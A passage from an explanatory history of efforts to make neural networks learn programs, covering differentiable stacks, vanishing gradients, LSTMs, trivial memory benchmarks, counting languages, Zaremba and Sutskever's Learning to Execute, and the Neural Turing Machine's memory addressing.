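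They instead gave a recurrent network an external stack and let it push or pop fractions of a symbol. An output of 0.6 pushes the current input symbol with a length of 0.6, and an output of −0.9 removes a length of 0.9 from the top. The network always reads the top 1.0 of the stack. Suppose the stack holds 0.9 of an a, then 0.6 of a b, then a full c. If the network pops 0.9, it next reads 0.6 b and 0.4 c. If it pops 0.899, it reads 0.001 a, 0.6 b and 0.399 c, which is almost the same. A small change in the weights therefore makes a small change in what the network reads, so gradient descent can adjust the stack operations along with the rest of the network. Researchers returned to this idea in the differentiable stacks of 2015.

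The error function required a legal string to end in an accepting state with an empty stack. The results depended heavily on the language:

| Language | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced parentheses | 50 strings of up to 8 symbols | Correct on all strings of up to 20 symbols, with errors on longer ones |
| 1ⁿ0ⁿ | 27 strings, then five rounds of adding misclassified ones | Correct on all strings of up to 20 symbols and on 20 random ones of up to 160 |
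| Palindromes with a marker in the middle | Up to 363 different strings, extra supervision and a special network | 4 errors on 29,523 strings of up to 9 symbols |

Sun and colleagues point out that for balanced parentheses the stack is only a counter, because the network never has to read which symbol is on top. For palindromes it must read the symbols themselves, and the ordinary versions of the network failed at this even with hints. Errors in the fractions could still compound in the final version. On the legal string ababcbaba, it should have popped four full symbols after the c. Instead it popped lengths of 0.998, 0.821, 0.867 and 0.276, each error making the next reading less clear, and finished with more than a full symbol still on the stack.

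Much of the success came from what the researchers already knew about the languages. Das, Giles and Sun (1992), in *Using Prior Knowledge in a NNPDA to Learn Context-Free Languages*, measured how much this knowledge helped. Presenting short strings first reduced the presentations needed to learn aⁿbⁿ from over 200,000 to about 108,000. The network did not learn aⁿbⁿcbᵐaᵐ without a teacher that used the grammar to stop each illegal string at its first wrong symbol. It learned palindromes when the examples came with brackets that in effect marked when to push and when to pop.

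Ronald Williams and David Zipser had earlier trained a recurrent network to act as the control unit of a Turing machine that checks whether parentheses are balanced. The training data gave the correct move, read and write operations for each string, so the network learned to imitate a program that its designers already had.

Starting with easy material also helped in other work. In simulations by Elman (1993), networks learned complex sentences only if they began with severely limited memory, though he notes that some other problems are easier to learn from the full data set. The need for prior knowledge persisted. In *The Neural State Pushdown Automata*, Mali, Ororbia and Giles (2019) found that many recurrent networks without it, including some with external memory, failed to converge and generalized poorly on context-free languages.

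### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Training also had a more basic problem that affected even tasks needing only one bit of memory. Sepp Hochreiter analyzed it in his 1991 diploma thesis in Munich, and Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi published essentially the same analysis in 1994.

For a single unit that feeds back to itself with weight w, each backward step multiplies the error signal by w times the slope of the activation function. If this factor is 0.9, the signal after 100 steps is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, times its original size, so an input from 100 steps ago has practically no influence on the weight change, even if the right answer depends on it entirely. If the factor is 1.1, the signal becomes almost 14,000 times larger, and the weight changes become so large that training is unstable.

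The sigmoid makes small factors likely, because its slope is never more than 0.25. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1996) explain in *Long Short-Term Memory* that the factor is therefore below 1 whenever w is between −4 and 4. Larger weights don't reliably help, since they tend to push the unit toward the flat ends of the sigmoid, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. A higher learning rate doesn't help either, because it scales up recent and distant contributions equally.

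Bengio and his co-authors connected the shrinking error signal to reliable storage. To hold a bit despite noise, a network must pull its state back after every small disturbance, so a disturbance at one step has less and less effect on later steps. The error signal measures that effect, so it shrinks at the same rate. The saturating units that protect a bit from noise therefore also make a network hard to train.

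### The additive memory cell

The LSTM avoids the repeated multiplication. Its memory cell adds new content to the old value:

s(t) = s(t−1) + i(t) · g(t)

Here g(t) is the candidate input and i(t) is the input gate, a unit with a value between 0 and 1. If s(t−1) changes by some amount, s(t) changes by the same amount, so the error signal inside the cell is multiplied by 1 at each step and is the same size after 100 steps.

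Without gates, such a cell works only on simple problems. The same input weight would have to let in the relevant item and keep out everything after it, so training would push the weight in opposite directions. The input gate avoids this by opening for the relevant item and closing for the rest. An output gate controls reading in the same way, so that the stored value doesn't disturb other units before it is needed. In 2000, Felix Gers and others added a forget gate, which multiplies s(t−1) and can clear the cell. This brings back some of the decay. At 0.99, the gate keeps 37% of the error signal after 100 steps, but at 0.9 it leaves the same 0.00003 as before.

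In *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested the original LSTM cell on the adding problem. The network reads a long list of random numbers between −1 and 1, two of them marked, and must output the sum of the marked pair at the end. With lists of at least 1,000 numbers, the network needed 853,000 training sequences on average, and then got about one of 2,560 test sequences wrong. An answer counted as correct if it was within 0.16 of the true sum. Keeping two numbers for hundreds of steps was an advance, although the program the network had to learn was a single addition.

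### Benchmarks that random guessing could solve

In the same paper, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber showed that several popular tests of long-term memory were easy. They drew every weight at random between −100 and 100, checked the network on 100 training sequences of 500 to 600 steps, and drew again until it classified all of them correctly. The successful networks also classified the test sequences correctly. Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio (1999), in *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing*, extended the comparison, with an author of some of the methods that guessing had beaten now on the team:

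| Task | Random guesses needed, on average | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| Latch (remember one bit) | 6 | 1,600 trials |
| Parity of the number of 1s | 2,906 | About 3,400 trials, with 12% error |
| Accept only strings of 1s | 182 | 23,000 to 46,000 sequences |
| Accept only repetitions of 10 | 1,511 | 77,000 to 200,000 sequences |
| Tell apart two 3-item openings | About 68,000 | 2,900 trials |

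The units in the table are not quite comparable, since one guess may require checking many sequences, and the earlier experiments mostly used shorter ones. The last row also corrects the 1996 paper, which reported only 718 guesses for a version of that task with a one-item opening. Guessing also did worse with noisy inputs, taking 41,400 guesses on parity.

Guessing succeeded because a large share of possible weights solve these tasks. The latch network has only three weights, and getting their signs right is almost enough. With weights this large, sigmoid units behave much like threshold units, which hold a bit indefinitely. Gradient descent usually starts from small weights, with which the signal from the first symbol fades long before the end of the sequence. So its failures on these tasks didn't mean good weights were rare.

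Most of these tasks need only a small finite automaton, which, unlike the stack in the Turing machine proof, hardly depends on the exact weights. Solving the benchmarks was therefore weak evidence that a method could learn more general programs. Schmidhuber and colleagues recommend trying random guessing first on any new benchmark, and using tasks on which guessing fails.

### Counting

Languages such as aⁿbⁿ were a better test, because no finite automaton recognizes them. In 2001, *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages* reported that LSTMs did better on context-free languages than earlier networks, including some specially designed ones. The LSTMs also learned aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which Gers and Schmidhuber, who wrote the paper, believed no recurrent network had done before.

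The solution was to count. One cell can go up for each a and down for each b, while another goes up for each b and down for each c. For aabbcc, idealized counters would look like this:

| Symbol | a | a | b | b | c | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First counter | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second counter | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When the first counter returns to zero, the next symbol must be c, and when the second reaches zero, the string must end. A modern replication, cybertronai's *anbn anbncn*, trains on n from 1 to 10 and works for much larger n. It uses "peephole" connections, which let the gates read the count in a cell even while its output gate is closed.

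A year later, Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and Schmidhuber (2002), in *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, replaced ordinary gradient descent with a method that also tracks how uncertain each weight is. After training on aⁿbⁿcⁿ with n up to 10, their network was correct for n up to 1,000 and more. If the upward and downward steps differed by even 0.1%, the counter would be a whole step off at n = 1,000, so training had found very precise weights. In Lan, Chemla and Katzir's much later experiments, the best LSTM failed on aⁿbⁿ at n = 73. The two studies differ in several ways, but they suggest that the training method matters a lot even when the network can represent the right answer.

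This is the strongest result of the period, though it falls well short of learning arbitrary programs. Counters can't check nested brackets of two kinds, for example. Rodríguez (2001), in *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting*, found that networks without the LSTM's gates also learned to count, some of which also copied and stored their counts.

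But such solutions were hard to find reliably. Tonkes, Blair and Wiles wrote in *Inductive Bias in Context-Free Language Learning* that recurrent networks can learn context-free tasks but that their learning performance is "unsatisfactory". When they fixed some weights at the values from a successful network and trained only the rest, fixing similar sets of weights could have very different effects. Gers and colleagues note that other early networks learned their small training sets without finding the general rule.

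### Weight matrices as programs

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who developed the LSTM with Hochreiter, has long regarded recurrent networks as general computers, with the weight matrix as the program and training as a search for a good one. He gave Serious Science a short proof that a few neurons can form a NAND gate and a network of NAND gates can emulate the chip in a laptop. This proves less than Siegelmann and Sontag did, because a fixed set of gates is a finite automaton, though a laptop is one too. The network would have to be enormous, because a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory stores almost 70 billion bits and it would need at least one unit for each.

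Schmidhuber added that early recurrent networks could not learn problems with long delays, so he didn't confuse the proof with a training result. But the view that weights are programs, which a 2016 symposium restated, did make ambitious goals seem natural. A network might even learn a learning algorithm. Schmidhuber's 2016 slides, *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*, describe a 1993 design for a network that could learn to run its own weight-change algorithm. They also describe a 2001 experiment in which Hochreiter trained an LSTM to learn quadratic functions faster than backpropagation does. The LSTM had learned a learning algorithm, though for a very narrow class of functions.

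The most program-like result in the slides came from a system Schmidhuber published in 2004, which searched directly through programs made from 61 basic instructions instead of training a recurrent network. It first solved 30 tasks based on the language 1ⁿ2ⁿ. Then, after about four days of search on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, it found a recursive program that solved the puzzle for every number of disks up to 30. Schmidhuber estimates that reusing part of the 1ⁿ2ⁿ solution made this search about 1,000 times faster.

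## 2013 to 2015: why researchers expected networks to learn programs

In the early 2010s, recurrent networks still had a reputation for being hard to train. Karpathy (2015) recalls in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* that this was the common wisdom when he started using them, and writes that experience led him to the opposite conclusion. Two results on real data, one in speech and one in translation, help explain why opinion changed.

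### Speech and translation

Graves, Mohamed and Hinton (2013) wrote in *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* that recurrent networks had been "disappointing" at speech recognition, because feedforward networks did better. They tested nine recurrent networks on identifying phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, in TIMIT, a standard set of recorded English sentences. Their best network got 17.7% of the phonemes wrong, which they believed was the lowest error yet recorded.

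Much of the gain came from stacking LSTM layers. Going from one layer to five cut the error rate from 23.9% to 18.4%. A network with simpler units had an error rate of 37.6%, compared with 18.6% for an LSTM with about as many weights. The comparison is rough, since Graves and his co-authors trained each network only once and had to train the simpler one differently. But the gap probably has more to do with training than with what the two networks could represent.

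In 2014, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le applied LSTMs to translation in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*. One LSTM read an English sentence into a vector of 8,000 numbers, and a second wrote the French sentence from that vector. They trained the model on 12 million sentence pairs and scored its output with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100. Five of these models together scored 34.8, compared with 33.3 for an older system that used tables of phrases and 37.0 for the best system on that test. A single model scored 30.6, which was below the phrase-based system.

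Even that score of 30.6 depended on feeding in the English words backwards. With the words in their normal order the score was 25.9, although reversing a sentence adds no information. Sutskever and his co-authors had no complete explanation, but they believed that reversal helped because it put the first English words close to the first French ones, which gave gradient descent some short connections to start from. So the same network, with the same data, did much better or worse depending on how easily training could get started.

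Kaiser and Sutskever later wrote in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* that using neural networks to learn algorithms attracted a lot of interest after these successes in language. One kind of network could learn to translate, caption images and transcribe speech, so it was natural to ask whether it could also learn to sort or multiply.

### From Turing completeness to learned programs

The case for expecting this can be written as an argument with three premises:

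1. A recurrent network with suitable weights can run any program.
2. Gradient descent has found good weights for very hard problems.
3. Of all the programs that fit the data, the shortest makes the best predictions about new data.
4. Therefore, with enough examples of a program's inputs and outputs, training a recurrent network should find the program.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in exactly this form. Different researchers supplied different pieces of it, and some of them doubted the conclusion.

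Siegelmann and Sontag proved that an idealized recurrent network can run any program if its numbers have unlimited digits and it has unlimited time. Siegelmann later wrote, with Stephen Chung, that unbounded precision is not practical, and they designed a network that adds neurons when it needs more memory. The translation network had 8,000 numbers in its state, or 256,000 bits if each takes 32 bits, which is plenty for adding numbers or sorting short lists. It also had to start answering as soon as the sentence ended. The limit on time matters more, because a network that gets one step per symbol can't run a slow algorithm however large its state is.

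Sutskever and colleagues made the boldest claim about gradient descent in the introduction to the translation paper, though they were writing about feedforward networks, not recurrent ones. They wrote that if some setting of a large network's weights gives good results, then "supervised backpropagation will find these parameters and solve the problem", provided the labeled examples contain enough information to determine the weights. They suggested that people being able to do a task very quickly is a sign that good weights exist.

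This claim is mathematically false. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest had proved in 1988 that training a network of just three threshold units is NP-complete in the worst case. The claim was a good rule of thumb for speech and images, and may have been meant as one, but applying it to programs is a problem.

In his New York University doctoral thesis, *Learning Algorithms from Data*, Zaremba (2016) explains how problems like translation differ from problems like addition. Translating between Polish and English requires facts about every word, so no short program can do it. Multi-digit addition needs only a small table, a carry and a way to step through the digits. A network can translate well by memorizing a great deal, and a slightly wrong translation is still useful. Memorizing sums is the wrong way to learn addition, however, and a slightly wrong rule gives wrong answers. The evidence that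 gradient descent worked came from problems like translation, but researchers hoped it would also work on problems like addition.

### The shortest program that fits the data

The premise about short programs goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in 1964. It relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. The list of whole numbers from 1 to 10,000 has low complexity, because one line of code prints it. A database of users and passwords has high complexity, because nothing much shorter than the database itself will reproduce it. Zaremba defines an algorithm as any function with low Kolmogorov complexity, and he takes Solomonoff to have proved that choosing the simplest function that fits guarantees the best possible generalization. (Solomonoff's own method averages over all programs that fit, with more weight on the shorter ones.)

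A simple version of the idea has a short proof. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of at most L bits. Suppose a program gives the wrong answer on more than a fraction ε of all inputs. The chance that it gets m randomly chosen examples right is at most (1 − ε)^m. So the chance that any such bad program of at most L bits fits all m examples is at most

2^(L+1) · (1 − ε)^m

With about 14,400 examples, the chance that any program of up to 200 bits fits them all but is wrong more than 1% of the time is below 1%. For a network with 2.5 million weights of 32 bits each, the same calculation gives about 5.5 billion examples. Networks often generalize far better than this bound guarantees, but it shows why a short description is useful.

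The guarantee covers only new inputs that come from the same source as the examples, so a program that fits sums of 20-bit numbers may be wrong on every sum of 2,000-bit numbers. In practice the shortest program often works on longer inputs too, since a special rule for long numbers would take extra code, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

Which program is shortest also depends on the programming language. Zaremba admits this but says he is mainly interested in cases with unlimited data, where the choice of language matters less.

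The bigger problem is finding the program. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Gradient descent reduces the error on the training examples without measuring how many bits it would take to write down the resulting network.

Researchers had some reasons to hope that training would find simple solutions anyway. Schmidhuber pointed out in *On Learning to Think* (2015) that reusing the same weights at every step can greatly reduce the number of bits needed to describe a network. Graves and colleagues added random noise to the weights during training, which tends to have roughly the same effect, because a network that has to work despite the noise can't depend on the last few digits of each weight.

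In 2024, Lan and colleagues tested the link directly by checking whether their hand-built LSTM for aⁿbⁿ was at an optimum of the quantities usually minimized in training. It wasn't, even when they added the usual penalties on large weights, which many people expect to favor general solutions. When they replaced these quantities with the number of bits needed to write down the network and its errors, the correct network became an optimum. A network with small weights doesn't necessarily have a short description, since a weight of 0.4837 is smaller than a weight of 1 but takes more bits to write down.

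The older search by Lan and colleagues, which scored networks by description length, also found provably correct networks for aⁿb²ⁿ and for aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ, where the number of c's is the sum of the other two counts. So Solomonoff's idea works fairly well when a search optimizes for description length. However, Abudy and colleagues note that the search did not find a network for nested brackets of two kinds, which they blame on the search rather than the objective.

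The argument was incomplete because nobody in 2014 had a reason to think that gradient descent prefers short programs strongly enough to find the right one.

### How strongly researchers put it

The weakest statements are only about what networks can represent, not what they can learn. For example, Geoffrey Hinton told students in his University of Toronto lecture slides that recurrent networks, with enough neurons and time, can compute anything the students' computers can. This is Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem in plain words.

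In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), Schmidhuber made the same point about personal computers and added that gradients provide a "search direction in algorithm space". This is true because the weights define an algorithm and the slope of the error shows how to change them, but following that direction doesn't necessarily produce a useful algorithm.

Karpathy wrote that if training an ordinary network is optimization over functions, then training a recurrent one is "optimization over programs". He also mentioned that recurrent networks are Turing complete, but compared this result to the universal approximation theorems and cautioned that "you shouldn't read too much into this. In fact, forget I said anything."

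Karpathy had some evidence that training finds small pieces of program. He trained LSTMs to predict the next character of Shakespeare, Wikipedia and a mathematics textbook, then examined individual memory cells. About 5% had learned something he could interpret. One cell kept track of whether the text was inside quotation marks, without being told to. Tracking quotation marks takes an algorithm, though a two-state automaton can run it. Later in the same post, he lists a problem with recurrent networks, which is that they "are not inductive", meaning that they memorize sequences very well but don't always generalize in the right way. People quote the slogan more often than this passage. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still describes recurrent networks as simple programs that learn what to do by training, in words close to Karpathy's but without his warning.

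Kaiser and Sutskever describe their Neural GPU, a network that learned binary multiplication, as "capable of learning arbitrary algorithms in principle". In support, they compare it to a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by one local rule, and such automata are known to be capable of multiplication. But this comparison only supports a claim about what the network can compute, and treating it as support for a claim about learning repeats a slip Hornik made in 1991. Kaiser and Sutskever do say in the same introduction that the Neural Turing Machine, an earlier system with the same "theoretical property", is hard to train.

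The least hedged statement about recurrent networks in particular comes from an advertisement for a 2016 symposium at NIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, called *Recurrent Neural Networks and Other Machines that Learn Algorithms*. The organizers, who hoped for thousands of attendees, called recurrent networks general-purpose computers and wrote that the networks can learn programs, which they store in their weights.

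Sutskever returned to the subject in *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*, a lecture he gave at MIT in 2017 or later, when he was research director of OpenAI. Starting from Solomonoff, he argues that the shortest program that does well on your data will generalize best, but that nobody can find it because small changes to a program cause massive changes in what it does. He proposes looking for small circuits instead, since backpropagation can find those. He calls this a "miraculous fact" and grants that it works only sometimes.

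Sutskever's argument about circuits differs from the one about Turing completeness, because a circuit has a fixed size and takes a fixed number of steps, so it needn't work on inputs of every length. He compares a 50-layer network to a parallel computer that runs for 50 steps. His argument also conflicts with Schmidhuber's picture of following a gradient through the space of algorithms. On this point, the fragile stack weights in Siegelmann and Sontag's proof support Sutskever's view.

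Zaremba was the most skeptical, although he worked on the problem more than almost anyone. He writes in his thesis that proofs about circuits show that good weights exist, but that "these weights might be hard to find by training". He expresses only a "hope" that networks could learn to encode algorithms. He lists among his contributions a model that is Turing complete in theory, but adds that in practice it can't solve any task that requires Turing completeness.

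"Belief" is too strong a word for the claim that gradient descent would find any program that a recurrent network can represent. Almost every written statement is hedged, and the one with the fewest conditions on training was about feedforward networks. Edward Grefenstette of DeepMind openly rejected the inference from what a network can represent to what it can learn. The development of the Neural Turing Machine also counts against such a belief, because ordinary recurrent networks were already Turing complete and anyone who thought that this was enough had no reason to build one.

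But several of these researchers clearly expected that networks of roughly this kind, perhaps with added memory, would soon learn general algorithms from examples, and they spent years working on this. "Belief" seems a fair word for that weaker claim. People are also usually bolder in conversation than in print, so the written record may understate their confidence.

### Learning to Execute

In October 2014 Zaremba and Sutskever tried the most literal version of the idea. They gave an LSTM the text of a short Python program, one character at a time, and trained it to write out what the program prints. To do this perfectly the network would have to learn the algorithm of a small interpreter. A program of this kind could look like this:

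```
n=3120
k=(n-208)
for x in range(5):
  k+=411
print((1964+k))
```

The correct output is 6931. The network starts with no information about what the symbols mean, such as that "+" means addition or that 7 comes after 6, so replacing every character with a different one throughout would make the task no harder for the network.

The programs could use addition, subtraction, multiplication, variables, if-statements and for-loops, and each ended by printing one integer. Two settings controlled the difficulty. "Length" was the maximum number of digits in the integers, and "nesting" was the number of times the generator combined operations.

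Zaremba and Sutskever also kept the programs simple enough to run in a single pass with a fixed amount of memory. They banned nested loops, and they capped one factor in each multiplication and the number of repetitions in each loop at four times the length setting (16 for four-digit integers). They did this because an LSTM does a fixed amount of work per character, and multiplying two long numbers takes more than that. They state that conventional recurrent networks can't evaluate arbitrary programs for the same reason. The experiment therefore never tested Turing completeness, which requires a network to be able to run for any number of steps.

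The LSTM had two layers of 400 cells and about 2.5 million weights. Training unrolled it for 50 steps at a time, so a long program and its output could fall into different segments, and the error signal could not travel between them.

At first the training went badly. Zaremba and Sutskever then compared four ways of choosing the training programs:

| Strategy | Training programs |
|---|---|
| Baseline | All at the target length and nesting |
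| Naive curriculum | Start with one-digit integers and nesting 1, add digits whenever progress stops, then raise the nesting and start again from one digit |
| Mixed | Pick a random length and nesting, up to the target, for every program |
| Combined | Take some programs from the naive curriculum and some from the mixed strategy |

The naive curriculum sometimes did worse than no curriculum. The combined strategy beat the other three at every difficulty.

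Zaremba and Sutskever suggest that a network trained only on five-digit numbers spreads them over its entire memory, because nothing in its training requires it to leave space for longer ones. When training moves on to six-digit numbers, the network has to reorganize its memory, which is difficult for gradient descent. Including a few hard examples from the start would prevent this. They did not examine the inside of the networks to test this hypothesis.

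They saw similar effects on a simpler task, in which the network read 5 to 65 digits and then repeated them. Reversing the input helped, as it had in translation, and so did showing it twice. The second copy contains nothing new, so in theory it should make no difference. Doing both worked best.

### How good the predictions were

Zaremba and Sutskever measured accuracy by character, so guessing at random among the 12 possible output characters would give about 8.3%. The trained networks did far better, but longer integers and deeper nesting made the task harder.

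All of these figures come from tests that used teacher forcing. When the network predicted the fifth digit of an answer, for example, it received the correct first four digits, even if it had got them wrong. Zaremba and Sutskever state this prominently and add that a network writing the whole answer on its own would almost surely score lower.

The appendix prints many sample predictions, which give a better feel for the results than the averages do. Here is a count of 49 of them, for the network trained with the combined strategy:

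| Digits | Nesting | Samples | Exactly right | Right, with the answer already in the program text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

In ten of the 49 programs, the answer is a number that already appears in the code, as in "print(6652)" or an if-statement that selects one of two constants. The network got all ten of these right, but only three of the other 39, which required arithmetic. The samples are few and may not be typical, but the difference is large.

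The wrong answers also follow a pattern. For 5997 − 738 the network wrote 5229 instead of 5259, and for 16 × 3071 it wrote 49626 instead of 49136. In all six wrong answers at the easiest setting, the first and last digits are correct and the mistakes are in the middle. The last digit of a sum or product depends only on the last digits of the inputs, so a small lookup table is enough to get it right. The first digit requires only a rough idea of the answer's size. The network failed on the middle digits, which require carrying correctly, so it seems to have learned to estimate.

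### What 99% on addition means

The paper's best-known result comes from a separate test on plain addition, with inputs such as "print(398345+425098)". The two numbers were always the same length, so the network didn't have to line them up. With the combined curriculum, the LSTM reached 99% accuracy on 9-digit numbers, far higher than with the naive curriculum.

This figure was also measured with teacher forcing. If it is a per-character accuracy, like the others, and errors are independent, the network would get all ten digits of a typical sum right about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Teacher forcing gives the network the correct earlier digits, which can act as hints. In 398345 + 425098, the leading digits 3 and 4 add up to 7, so a correct first digit of 8 shows that the next column produces a carry.

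Zaremba and Sutskever point out that a network can score 99% without having learned to add. It could add each column separately and ignore carries, or memorize all the sums of two-digit numbers and join them together, and still get many digits right.

A slightly better shortcut works out each digit from its own column and the two columns to the right, and guesses when those aren't enough. A carry from further away can affect the digit only if the two columns on the right each add up to exactly 9. For random digits that happens one time in a hundred, and a guess is right about half the time, so the rule gets about 99.5% of digits right. It still can't reliably add 4445 and 5555, where the carry has to cross three columns that each add up to 9.

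Testing on longer numbers would expose a rule like this, because the rule has more chances to fail in a long sum. The paper doesn't include such a test. Zaremba and Sutskever kept the training and test programs separate but drew both from the same distribution. They write that they don't know how much the network relies on memorization, and they leave tests on very different examples for future work.

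Zaremba reported in his thesis that LSTMs could not copy sequences longer than those in their training data or add longer numbers. He also tested whether the networks had learned the right rule and were just making occasional errors. If so, averaging several networks should have produced perfect answers, but it didn't. Larger networks did better but never mastered the task, and he thought they were simply memorizing more.

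He concluded that networks trained with the methods of the time were unlikely to learn addition through more computing power alone, and that the algorithms had to change. Networks of 2.5 million weights were limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. But the conclusion explains why he and others then gave the network a separate memory to read from and write to, so that it no longer had to store everything in its state.

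## October 2014: the Neural Turing Machine

In the same month as *Learning to Execute*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka of Google DeepMind released *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), which describes a network with a separate memory. They start from Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem, writing that recurrent networks are Turing complete and can therefore simulate arbitrary procedures, "*if* properly wired", but that "what is possible in principle is not always what is simple in practice". They redesigned the network to make the right wiring easier to find through training.

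"Neural Turing Machines" pointed out that computer programs rely on elementary operations, branching and external memory, and that machine learning had largely neglected the last two. It gave a neural network an external memory, much as Turing had given a finite automaton a tape, and described the result as "a practical mechanism for learning programs".

A separate memory also lets a network store more without adding weights. Doubling the number of cells in an LSTM roughly quadruples the weights that training has to set, whereas doubling the rows of memory in a Neural Turing Machine adds none.

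### Reading and writing every row at once

The machine consists of a controller and a memory. The controller, either a feedforward network or an LSTM, receives inputs and produces outputs like any other network. At each step it also sends instructions to one or more heads, which read from the memory and write to it, and at the next step it receives what they read. In all the experiments, the memory had 128 rows of 20 numbers.

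A digital computer reads one row at a time. Gradient descent can't easily train a network to do this, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the choice of row unchanged, and so the error has no useful slope. Graves and colleagues instead used soft addressing, in which a head reads all the rows at once, each to a different degree. If M(i) is row i and w(i) is the head's weight on it, the head reads

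r = w(1)M(1) + w(2)M(2) + ... + w(N)M(N)

where the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Suppose a head has 0.9 of its weight on a row that holds a 1 and 0.1 on a row that holds a 0. It reads 0.9, and it would read 0.91 if a little more weight moved to the first row, so training can tell which way to go. Sun and his colleagues had done something similar in 1993 by pushing and popping fractions of a symbol, but their network could only reach the top of a stack.

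Writing has two stages, modeled on the gates of an LSTM. The head first erases part of each row and then adds something new:

M(i) ← M(i) · (1 − w(i)e)

M(i) ← M(i) + w(i)a

The controller outputs the erase vector e, with entries between 0 and 1, and the add vector a. To replace a number with 0.2, for example, it sets e to 1 and a to 0.2. If the head has weight 0.9 on a row that holds 0.6, the new value is 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.24. If the remaining 0.1 is on a neighboring row that holds 1, that row drops to 0.92. A blurred write therefore stores a slightly wrong value and also changes another row. Long computations need sharp weightings for this reason, even though training needs weightings that can change gradually.

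### How a head finds a row

The weighting w comes from four operations, which the controller steers with a key k, a strength β, a gate g, a set of shift weights s and an exponent γ:

| Operation | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup by content | c(i) = exp(β · cos(k, M(i))) / Σⱼ exp(β · cos(k, M(j))) | Favors rows that resemble the key |
| Interpolation | u(i) = g · c(i) + (1 − g) · (previous weighting of row i) | Mixes the lookup with the head's last position |
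| Shift | v(i) = Σⱼ u(j) · s(i − j) | Moves the weighting along the rows |
| Sharpening | w(i) = v(i)^γ / Σⱼ v(j)^γ | Concentrates the weighting again |

In the lookup, cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A larger strength β puts more of the weight on the rows most similar to the key. If one of the 128 rows matches the key perfectly and the other 127 have a similarity of 0, the matching row gets 54% of the weight with β = 5 and 99% with β = 10.

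The gate, g, controls whether the head uses this lookup. At g = 1 the head jumps to the matching row, and at g = 0 it stays at its last position. The shift then moves the weighting back one row, forward one row or not at all. Row numbers wrap around, so the row after the last is the first.

The shift weights are usually not exactly 0 or 1, so every shift blurs the weighting a little. Take a head that sits entirely on row 3, with g = 0 and shift weights of 0.1 for one row back, 0.8 for staying and 0.1 for one row forward:

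| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 | Row 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After the shift | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| After sharpening with γ = 2 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.970 | 0.015 | 0 |
| After sharpening with γ = 3 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0 |
| After two shifts without sharpening | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For γ = 3, the head cubes the three weights to get 0.001, 0.512 and 0.001, then divides each by their sum, 0.514. Without sharpening, row 3 would have only about a fifth of the weight after twenty steps, and the head would read an average of many rows. With γ = 2 at every step, the weight on row 3 settles at about 0.96. *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026), a redesign, still includes a sharpening step for this reason.

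Sharpening also reduces errors when a head moves. If the controller gives a weight of 0.8 to moving forward, 0.15 to staying and 0.05 to moving back, an exponent of 3 puts more than 99% of the weight on the next row. In Siegelmann and Sontag's stack code, each pop multiplies any existing error by about four. The Neural Turing Machine instead restores a head's position to nearly a discrete value at every step, much as saturating units restore a stored bit. This is probably a large part of why gradient descent could find working programs for it. But sharpening helps only if the right row has the most weight, because it adds weight to whichever row already has the most.

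The operations combine in three ways. A head can jump to a row by its content, jump to a row and then move to its neighbor, or step through the rows one after another. Graves and colleagues note that lookup by content could in principle do all of this alone, since each row could store its own address, but they found that a built-in shift was "essential for some forms of generalisation". The shift therefore made a large difference to what the machine learned, even though it added nothing to what the machine could compute in principle. Other researchers often left the shift out, according to *Learning Operations on a Stack with Neural Turing Machines* (2016), which kept both kinds of addressing.

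### Copying

Graves and colleagues tested the machine on five tasks. They trained a separate network for each and compared it with an ordinary LSTM of three layers. These are the inputs and the sizes of the networks, with a feedforward controller for the Neural Turing Machine:

| Task | Training inputs | Weights, Neural Turing Machine | Weights, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 to 20 vectors of 8 bits | 17,162 | 1,352,969 |
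| Repeat copy | 1 to 10 vectors, 1 to 10 repeats | 16,712 | 5,312,007 |
| Associative recall | 2 to 6 items of 18 bits | 146,845 | 1,344,518 |
| Dynamic N-grams | 200 bits | 14,656 | 331,905 |
| Priority sort | 20 vectors with priorities | 508,305 | 384,424 |

In the copy task, the network reads a list of random vectors and an end marker, then has to write out the whole list without further input. The Neural Turing Machine learned the task much faster than the LSTM, which had almost 80 times as many weights, and ended with a lower error. Both networks could copy lists of up to 20 vectors. On longer lists the LSTM's accuracy fell quickly, and the part it copied correctly got shorter as the list grew.

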